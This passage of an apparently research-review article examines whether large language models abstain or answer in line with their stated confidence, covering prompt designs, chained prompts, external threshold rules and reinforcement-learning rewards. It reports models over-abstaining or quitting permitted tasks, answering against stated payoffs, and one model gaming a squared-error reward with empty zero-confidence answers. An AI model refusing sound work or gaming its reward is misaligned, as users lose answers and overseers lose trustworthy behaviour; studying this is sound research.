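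*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* provides the best comparison for accuracy. It repeats its classification tasks without the request for confidence, and accuracy didn't change. In instruction-tuned models, none of the measures of output scores changed significantly. In base models, which lack that tuning, the average scores and their variance shifted slightly.

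The small shift in base models may be a response to example confidence scores rather than to the request itself. Their prompts included two worked examples with confidence scores, and removing the request also removed those scores. When the researchers varied the scores on three tasks, accuracy tended to be highest when the two were close but not identical. A score that the model reads before answering can therefore affect its answer, even when the score refers to a different question.

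These tests have little bearing on abstention, because the models had to answer every question. One prompt told them to pick the closest option even if they were unsure. The models also gave their answers before their ratings and without explanation, so the ratings could not affect the answers. The null result covers only the effect of asking for a rating, and only in fairly small models well behind the strongest of 2026.

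In another comparison from the same paper, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times and the most common answer won. Accuracy was 73.1% when the model reported no confidence, and 78.3% when it rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and those ratings weighted the votes. The gain could come from the weighting, from asking for the ratings, or from both. Counting the rated answers equally would separate the two effects.

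The closest evidence on abstention comes from Zong and colleagues, who tested what each part of their I-CALM prompt contributed. To see whether a model was withholding the right answers or the wrong ones, they made it give a best guess after each abstention and calculated

J = (share of wrong answers withheld) − (share of right answers withheld).

A model that withholds answers at random has a J of about 0, and one that withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones has a J of 1. With an ordinary instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld 87.7% of its wrong answers but also 53.2% of its right ones, for a J of 0.345.

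Zong and colleagues tested the parts of their prompt separately and concluded that asking for confidence prevents this kind of indiscriminate abstention, while announcing a reward for abstaining has the largest effect overall. This is some evidence that the request can change which answers a model withholds. But their prompt also sets out payoffs and principles for responsible answering, and the request might have much less effect in a prompt that gives the model no other reason to weigh its uncertainty.

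### An experiment that would isolate the effect

There is little evidence on whether asking for a confidence rating by itself changes whether a model abstains. The experiment would be easier to run on models than on people, who remember a question after answering it. A model that isn't trained between queries has only the text of the conversation to work from, so researchers can delete the rating and see what the model would have chosen without it.

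The model would first draft an answer. In a later prompt, it would be given the penalty and would choose whether to submit the answer or abstain, with no instructions on how to use confidence. Only the text between these two steps would vary.

| Text between the draft and the decision | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| A notice that a confidence rating will follow the decision | With the baseline: effect of expecting a rating |
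| A rating of something irrelevant, such as the question's length | With the baseline: effect of any extra question |
| The model's own confidence rating | With the irrelevant rating: effect of reporting confidence |
| The same rating with a different number | With the model's own rating: effect of the number itself |

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used a similar method in simulations of trust between people. The researchers gave each model its own earlier beliefs, or altered versions of them, as context to see how closely the simulated behaviour followed those beliefs.

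The experiment would need many questions. RiskEval used 128 questions for each of two of its question sets. If a model abstains about 30% of the time, 128 independent questions per version would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between two versions, while 1,000 would give about 4. Using the same questions in every version would usually narrow the margin further.

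Altering the ratings would be most informative if researchers did it at different penalties. Suppose they change a rating from 95% to 60%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold for submitting an answer is 50%, so a model that treats the rating as its probability of being right should submit either way. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 90.9%, so the same model should submit at 95% and abstain at 60%. A model that merely becomes more cautious when it reads a lower number might abstain more at both penalties.

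## Does telling a model how to use its confidence change its choices?

A prompt can ask a model for a confidence rating and also tell it how to use that rating. It can just remind the model to consider its confidence, or it can supply the confidence threshold or split the work into steps. Each of these prompts leaves a different amount for the model to work out, so comparing them can help locate the step at which models fail.

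There are two main explanations for why models answer when the payoffs favour abstaining. Wu and colleagues suggest that models can do the necessary calculation but often don't when they also have to answer a question and estimate their confidence. If so, models should do better when the prompt includes part of the calculation. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, in which case the way the prompt presents the option to decline should matter more.

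### A general reminder

RiskEval also tested an otherwise unchanged prompt that told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were "not confident enough". Abstention rates, regret and policy consistency were nearly identical under the two prompts. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated a penalty for errors.

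Wang and colleagues conclude that underspecified instructions don't explain the failure to abstain, but their reminder doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. A model that treats 50% as enough would be following the instruction if it answered at 60%, whatever the penalty. The models also still had to derive the threshold themselves and give their answer before their confidence. A more specific instruction might work even though this reminder didn't.

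### Telling agents when to stop

More specific instructions change how often AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) give up on a task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details, such as which Alice Smith should get access to a house. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

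Each agent worked under three prompts. One didn't mention quitting, and another told the agent it could quit at any time. The third told it that it must quit in any of four situations, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The table shows the results for half of the models.

| Model | Quit rate, option only | Quit rate, with conditions | Safety, no option → with conditions | Helpfulness, no option → with conditions |
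|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 18.8% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 34.7% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit conditions raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that clear instructions can overcome, and that they mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

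The scores don't support the second conclusion. Claude 4 Sonnet finished only 28% of its tasks under the explicit conditions. If quitting had earned no points, its average helpfulness score could have been at most 0.28 × 3 = 0.84, but it was 1.03. The scoring model must have given points for some of the tasks the agent quit, perhaps because the agent explained what information was missing. Helpfulness scores could then stay high even if the agent quit tasks it would have done well.

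Safety scores can't show whether a model is selective about which tasks it quits either, because stopping is usually safe. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72% of its tasks at random and scored 3 for safety on each, its average would have been about 2.45, which is higher than its actual score. The evidence of selectivity is better for GPT-5, whose safety score rose by 0.33 while it quit only 17 tasks. Quitting 17 tasks at random would have raised the score by at most about 0.14, so GPT-5 must have quit unusually risky tasks or been more careful on the ones it continued.

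None of the agents reported a confidence number, so the experiment doesn't show whether their decisions to stop depended on confidence. An agent can stop because it notices a missing detail in a request, without estimating its chance of success.

### A named threshold

In the fourth phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave models an explicit confidence threshold, T%. They instructed the models to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and rate their chance of being right from 0 to 100, without writing the rating down. If the rating was above T%, the model had to give its answer. If it was below, the model had to reply "5", the option for consulting an all-knowing "oracle" model. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, using the same 1,000 questions as before.

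All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. To measure how closely they followed it, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices, using the threshold, the question's difficulty and the model's log-probability confidence from Phase 1. The fitted regression gives an indifference threshold, at which a model with confidence *C* is equally likely to answer or abstain:

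indifference threshold = shift + weight × C.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1 and a shift of 0, so its indifference threshold would equal its confidence.

| Model | Weight on confidence | Shift (percentage points) | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence | Policy temperature (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 31.0 |
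| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67.1% | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 75.7% | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 53.5% | 16.6 |

GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. When its confidence was below about 54%, the formula gives a negative indifference threshold, so GPT-4o was more likely to abstain than answer even at a threshold of zero. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. The offer of an oracle may be part of the reason. If consulting one carries no penalty, it is the better choice whenever an answer might be wrong.

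The policy temperatures show that the models switched gradually from answering to abstaining. If the instructed threshold is 31 points above GPT-4o's indifference threshold, GPT-4o still answers 27% of the time.

DeepSeek seems to come closest to following the instruction, but the indifference thresholds in the table leave out the regression's difficulty term. If Kumaran and colleagues entered difficulty as they did in Phase 2, those thresholds apply to questions that GPT-4o never got right. For a question of average difficulty, the indifference threshold at 80% confidence would be about 96% for DeepSeek and about 62% for Gemma, so DeepSeek would be too willing to answer typical questions.

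Raising the threshold by 10 points also made GPT-4o's answers more accurate, but only by about 1.1 percentage points. If GPT-4o were well calibrated and followed a 90% threshold, more than 90% of the answers it gave would be right. It probably fell well short of that, since it got 64% right when it had to answer everything.

Stated confidence from Phase 1 improved predictions of these choices for all four models, though only slightly for DeepSeek. For Gemma, it improved predictions more than log-probability confidence did. As in Phase 2, the prompt didn't include these ratings.

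Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the models' decision rule but left their confidence largely unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence predicted choices at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before giving any threshold, so it couldn't show whether the instruction changed it. A better test would measure confidence again after each instruction, as a share of the probability given to the four real answers.

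Gemma's results also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced over 80% abstention when the threshold was 100%. They used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention. Gemma's figures therefore come from a prompt chosen for its effect, and it may respond much less to an ordinary one.

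### Thresholds that small models ignore

Moon tested four smaller open models on short factual questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each was tested at three stages of training. Every prompt gave the threshold and told the model to abstain below it, and some also told it to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. With the line, abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but a model following the threshold should have answered many more questions at 0.5. In the worst case, a model answered 40% of the questions at a higher threshold after declining them at a lower one, so it failed Moon's check for following the rule.

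The models' stated confidence had little to do with their choices. Moon found that they answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This difference was no longer statistically reliable under a different grading method.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right, so Moon also gave them that number. On 50 questions, the prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Even a model that switched gradually between answering and abstaining around the right thresholds could score 0.22.

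These small models therefore fail at the comparison itself. Larger models do better. GPT-4o and the other models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment clearly responded to the threshold. Moon notes that the four frontier models in the case study in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had declined every question.

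### Answering, estimating and deciding in separate steps

Wu and colleagues tested whether models do better when they answer, estimate their confidence and make the decision in separate steps. They used six models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. The questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a broad set of academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

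The models often answered when they had nothing to gain. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused only 6–42% of the questions. Wu and colleagues then gave them the same payoffs in a gamble with four choices and no question. The models refused 93–99% of the time, which shows that they could recognize a bad bet.

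The main experiment compared four kinds of prompt. The first asked for an answer without mentioning payoffs or refusal. The second stated the payoffs and allowed the model to refuse. The third told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and work out the expected value, all in one reply. The fourth used a separate prompt for each of these steps and passed each result to the next prompt.

The table gives average scores over the six models. Wu and colleagues divided each score by the highest possible score, so a perfect score is 1 and refusing every question scores 0.

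| Prompt | MedQA, +1 right, −8 wrong | MMLU, +1 right, −8 wrong | GPQA, +1 right, −8 wrong | GPQA, +8 right, −1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Chained prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Stating the payoffs helped only a little when errors were heavily penalized, and listing the steps in one prompt added almost nothing. Chaining the prompts helped a lot, but the models still did worse on MedQA and GPQA than if they had refused every question.

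Overconfidence seems to account for much of the remaining loss. With chained prompts, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA when the penalty for a wrong answer was 8 points, but −1.12 when it was only 4. The same set of answers would score higher with the smaller penalty, so GPT-4o must have answered many more questions in that condition. The threshold for answering is 88.9% confidence with a penalty of 8 and 80% with a penalty of 4. GPT-4o would behave this way if it often stated a confidence between those two figures for answers that were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, scoring −0.41 with a penalty of 8 and −0.89 with a penalty of 4. In both models, chaining probably made the choice follow the stated confidence more closely, but that confidence was too high.

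When the reward for a right answer was much larger than the penalty for a wrong one, chaining made the results worse. Even a blind guess was worth making, but the models still refused some questions. In such cases, Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to refuse.

Models explicitly calculated the expected value much more often with chained prompts. Without that calculation, a model could answer when it should have refused, or refuse when it should have answered. In one response, the model refused to answer at 95% confidence because the possible loss of 8 points seemed too large, although answering had the higher expected value.

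Chaining also generally made the answers more accurate and the confidence better calibrated, so the gains didn't come only from better decisions. On MMLU, models were better calibrated when the prompt asking for their confidence showed only the letter of their answer than when it also included their reasoning. The letter-only prompt led to better scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Two early reasoning models also benefited from chaining. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 with the payoffs stated to −0.52 with chained prompts, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from −1.41 to −0.23. All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted its threshold to the terms of a bet within a single prompt, so the strongest recent models may need chaining less.

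### A failed calculation or a habit of answering?

Wu and colleagues' results fit their view that models fail to do the calculation as part of a larger task, but a habit of answering questions could produce the same results. The pure gamble contains no question, so refusing it doesn't conflict with such a habit. In the chained version, the model answers before deciding whether to submit its answer. Both changes make the calculation easier and weaken the effect of any such habit.

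Excessive refusals are harder to explain as a habit of answering. Wu and colleagues' models sometimes refused when a wrong answer carried no penalty, and GPT-4o often abstained when Kumaran and colleagues set a threshold of only 10%. Any tendency to answer also isn't fixed. One line about the reply format made Moon's models decline nearly everything, and a paraphrase had a similar effect on Gemma.

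But a failure to calculate doesn't easily explain RiskEval's results. Two of its ten models could reason at length before answering and should easily have worked out that a penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11, yet they still answered nearly every question. Bonagiri and colleagues' agents also rarely faced a difficult calculation, yet many carried on with unclear requests until the prompt told them when to stop.

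The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the decision. The wording of the prompt strongly affects whether a model treats abstaining as a normal reply. Once it does, the model still has to derive the threshold and compare its confidence with that threshold. Large models improve when the prompt leaves less of this for them to work out, but the small models Moon tested failed even when they only had to compare two numbers.

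Stating the confidence threshold in RiskEval's prompt would help separate the explanations. With a penalty of 10, the prompt could tell the model to answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. If models then began to decline questions they rated below 91%, they had probably been failing to work out the threshold. If they kept answering, researchers could offer them a bet with the same confidence and payoffs but no question attached. Models that declined the bet but still answered the question would be answering out of habit.

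### Applying the threshold from outside

An external rule avoids both problems because a program makes the decision instead of the model. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model in RiskEval would have scored under such a rule. The table covers five of these models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and abstaining on every question would score 0.

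| Model | Score with its own choices | Score with the external rule | Choices the rule leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | −0.610 | −0.033 | 12% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | −0.790 | −0.369 | 49% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 62% |

The rule almost eliminated GPT-5-nano's losses, mainly by withholding most of its answers. None of the ten models scored above zero on this exam at these penalties, so declining every question would have been better. On the easier GPQA Diamond, the rule raised three models above zero, but none scored higher than 0.007.

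The last column measures policy consistency, since the rule changes only choices that conflict with the model's stated confidence. The rule therefore helps overconfident models less. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained the least of the ten models, and Qwen3-Next-Think's confidence was high enough for roughly half of its answers to pass, though most of them were wrong.

Recalibrating the confidence first could fix this if the correction also holds for new questions. Moon tested an external rule based on the probability a model gave to "correct" when asked about its earlier answer. This probability was adjusted using answers that had already been graded. Under this rule, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers accepted.

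When Moon calibrated the external rule on marked answers to the test questions themselves, the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon calibrated the rule on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, it did worse at 0.75 than the prompt that had made the models decline almost everything. An external rule therefore needs marked answers to questions similar to those the model will face.

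## Does training change the choices or only the numbers?

Training changes a model's weights, whereas the effects of a prompt, and anything the model learns from its failures during a conversation, end with that conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the highest-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can depend on the model's answer, its stated confidence, or its choice between answering and abstaining, and improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others.

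### Why ordinary training favours answering

For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves more generally that if a grader gives only full marks or none, and none for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

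Public benchmarks also reward guessing, and developers want high scores on them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions scores 60 if it abstains on the rest, but can expect to score 70 if it guesses.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Substituting this penalty for λ in the decision threshold, λ/(1 + λ), gives *t*. With a target of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, so the guessing model can expect 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 points, while the model that abstains keeps its 60.

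The paper defines behavioural calibration as answering only when the chance of being right is above the target. A model can do this without reporting a number, and an auditor can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. But the prompt has to state the target. A model with 70% confidence should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain if it is 9, so no single policy is best when the penalty is not stated.

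If the penalty never varies during training, a model can earn high rewards by becoming more cautious in general, without learning to take the penalty into account. To find out which it has learned, researchers have to change the penalty after training and see whether the model's choices change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues for different incentives but doesn't train a model under them.

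### Rewarding an accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the usual reward for a right answer but subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The table shows what the model would earn by reporting different levels of confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

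| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honest reporting earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted part is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The remaining p² grows with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, a model could bring its squared error to zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

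Although this reward improves a model's stated confidence, its formula keeps the old incentive to answer and gives the model no reason to abstain. Declining to answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, whereas an answer with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, which is positive however unlikely the answer is to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't reliably answer some of the questions. The table compares four versions of the model on expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

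| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers, half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

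Rewarding accurate confidence nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error by 0.34 on HotpotQA and by 0.25 on the other questions. Ordinary training also lowered the error on HotpotQA, probably because the model's accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence, but it made calibration worse on the other questions.

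The gain in calibration came mainly from the reward for accurate confidence. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for accurate confidence had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

The model had to answer every question, so these experiments don't test whether its choices follow its confidence. Damani and colleagues did use the stated confidence, but in a voting rule applied outside the model. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted the votes by confidence, which gave better accuracy than counting the votes equally.

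Training a model when to abstain can do little to improve its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues took the version that had earned half a point for abstaining, told it not to abstain during the test, and asked for its confidence, which was only slightly better calibrated than after ordinary training. They point out that such a reward trains a model to distinguish confidence above 50% from confidence below it, but not 60% from 95%.

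### Does better confidence carry over to other questions?

A trained model might report accurate confidence only on the kind of question it trained on, or only when asked in a familiar way. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tested both by measuring discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, before and after training. The figures below come from one of its two sets of AUC results.

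| Test questions | Training | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Same questions set, same way of asking | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro | Grade-school maths, same way of asking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Medical | Three other sets, same way of asking | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Legal | Three other sets, same way of asking | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Three sets, different way of asking | 0.57 | 0.57 |
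| Medical | Three sets, different way of asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Training on a mixture of subjects improved the model's reported confidence on medical questions, which were not in its training, but helped little on legal ones. Training on a single unrelated subject did almost nothing for MMLU-Pro. Asking for confidence in a different form removed nearly all of the gain. The model seems to have learned a skill tied to the form of the question, since better access to a general estimate of its own knowledge should have helped with both forms. Acting on confidence is a larger change of task than reporting it in a different form, so there is little reason to expect gains in reporting to carry over to choices.

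The effect of training can also vary with the subject. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) found that one vendor's "decision training" improved calibration for sorting customer requests but worsened it for judging financial sentiment.

### Rewarding the choice to abstain

The obvious way to train choices is to include the penalty for wrong answers from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who tested chained prompts.) For each problem, they drew a confidence target *t* at random between 0 and 1 and stated the target and the penalty in the prompt. The model gained 1 point for a right answer, scored 0 for "I don't know"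 and lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

The model abstained more as training went on, but the target in the prompt had little effect on how often it did so. It abstained too much even with a target of 0, when it had nothing to lose by guessing, and it still gave wrong answers with a target of 100%. This is the clearest example of a model learning to abstain more often without learning to adjust to the target, although Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

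They blame the noise from constantly changing targets. Their training method, GRPO, may also have kept the size of the penalty from mattering. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 99 therefore has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the model learns to abstain in both cases. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

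Wu, Liu and colleagues had more success when they let a program decide whether to answer. The model stated a confidence *q*, and the program abstained whenever the target *t* was higher than *q*. They rescaled the payoffs so that a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2*t* − 1, which keeps the threshold at *t*. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Rewarding the program's good choices across all thresholds is therefore the same as rewarding the model for stating an accurate confidence.

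On 100 very hard maths problems, this training raised the AUC of the model's confidence to 0.902, from 0.715 before training and 0.786 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where the AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704 and calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu, Liu and colleagues call this a transferable "meta-skill".

The model's ability to rank answers transferred much better than its ability to estimate how likely they were to be right. It got only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its confidence was still far too high. An external rule that released answers with at least 50% confidence would have made the right decision on 54% of the questions, compared with 94% for declining every question.

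*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) revisits the failed experiment and claims that training made models adjust their choices to the confidence target in the prompt, with no external rule. If independent tests confirm this, the result would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a rule for abstaining. The paper also criticizes training with a fixed reward for abstaining, because this builds in one attitude to risk that users can't change later.

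Other methods vary the reward by question rather than by what the user wants. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It first measures how often a model gets each training question right, then uses this to set the reward for abstaining on that question. *CalibraRL* (2026) makes a similar adjustment during training, for models that answer from retrieved documents. The reward for abstaining rises with the probability that the model's true success rate on the question is below half. For example, if a model gets two of eight attempts right, that probability is 91%, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand.

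Such rewards should teach a model which questions to decline, which is better than teaching it to decline more of everything. But the default threshold in *CalibraRL* is 50%, and the prompt doesn't specify another, so at best the model learns to decline the right questions for that threshold. A user who wanted answers only at 95% confidence would need a differently trained model or an external rule.

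### Teaching models to apply costs

Another approach, supervised fine-tuning, trains models to reproduce examples of good decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Some of these researchers had also worked on the medical experiment in which choices contained information missing from the stated probability. As in that experiment, the decisions concern outside events rather than whether the model's own answer is right.

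They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, for example of a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene when the probability of dropping out is at least

100/(100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

The prompts used five pairs of costs, with thresholds between 9.1% and 90.9%, and presented each pair in eight forms, such as an insurance purchase, a bet or a ratio. None stated the threshold.

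Before training, when the models gave a probability and an action without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities they gave, by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence hadn't changed.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues built each training example by averaging five probabilities that the model had given without seeing any costs, then pairing the average with the action that followed from it. They never taught the models the true outcomes, so the training could make a model's actions agree with its beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. In one version, models learned to give only the probability and the action, and in the other they also learned to write out the calculation.

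The tests covered five subjects that were absent from training, as well as new descriptions of the costs. The harder tests used a type of description that training had left out entirely, such as those involving bets and trades.

Models that gave only a probability and an action did almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. For five of the six models, the two error rates were within 3 percentage points of each other, and the sixth had a lower error rate on new subjects. The models did worse on types of description left out of training, where 16% to 43% of actions still contradicted the stated probability, though every model did better than before training.

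Writing out the calculation worked best on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. But on entirely new types of description, three trained models did worse than their untrained versions had when just prompted to reason step by step. They seem to have learned to do the calculation when it was laid out in a familiar way, but to have had trouble finding the right costs when it wasn't.

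The pattern was reversed for the stability of the probability. In models that answered directly, new descriptions of the costs barely changed the unwanted shift in the probability, but new subjects made it two to three times as large.

The models learned more than caution. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained separate versions on prompts that sometimes replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. These models had to say what was missing and decline to decide. When answering directly, they correctly identified whether and which costs were missing in 85% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 11% to 43% before training. They couldn't have done this well by always declining, because half of the prompts gave both costs.

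Learning to spot missing costs interfered with the models' decisions. When both costs were present, 12–27% of the models' actions contradicted their stated probabilities. Passing these cases to a separately trained model that wrote out the calculation reduced this to 2–18%.

These models learned something closer to a general rule than the models trained to abstain did. Their choices depended on the costs, and the improvement carried over to new subjects and partly to new descriptions. The written calculation also starts from the stated probability, so this training directly encourages the model to base its choice on that number. Changing the probability partway through a reply would show whether it does. A further test would use new cost ratios. Training and testing used the same five, so a model could do well by learning a cut-off for each without learning how to derive one from the costs.

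### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, studied a different choice. A model could answer a four-option question itself or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it. Consulting the expert also cost a fixed fee *f* and a waiting cost *w*, even if the expert was wrong. If the expert's accuracy is *a* and the model's confidence in its own answer is *c*, consulting is worthwhile when

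c < a − f − w.

If the expert is 80% accurate and there is no fee but a 0.3-point penalty for waiting, consulting the expert earns 0.5 points on average. So a model with 70% confidence should answer for itself.

The main experiment tested seven small and medium-sized open models on 2,291 questions. It used 54 combinations of expert accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), fee (three levels) and waiting cost (six levels). Confidence here is based on log-probabilities from a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert, adjusted by temperature scaling.

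At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 points even if the expert was right, whereas it would have scored 0 by answering alone and getting it wrong. The models still consulted the expert on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. Answering alone always scored higher, so this result doesn't depend on measuring the models' confidence.

The main experiment excluded models that almost never or almost always asked for help when an 80% accurate expert was free, so these rates may not be typical. You et al. also tested a broader group of 46 models, including some commercial ones, on fewer questions. At the highest waiting cost, 28 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 more than half the time.

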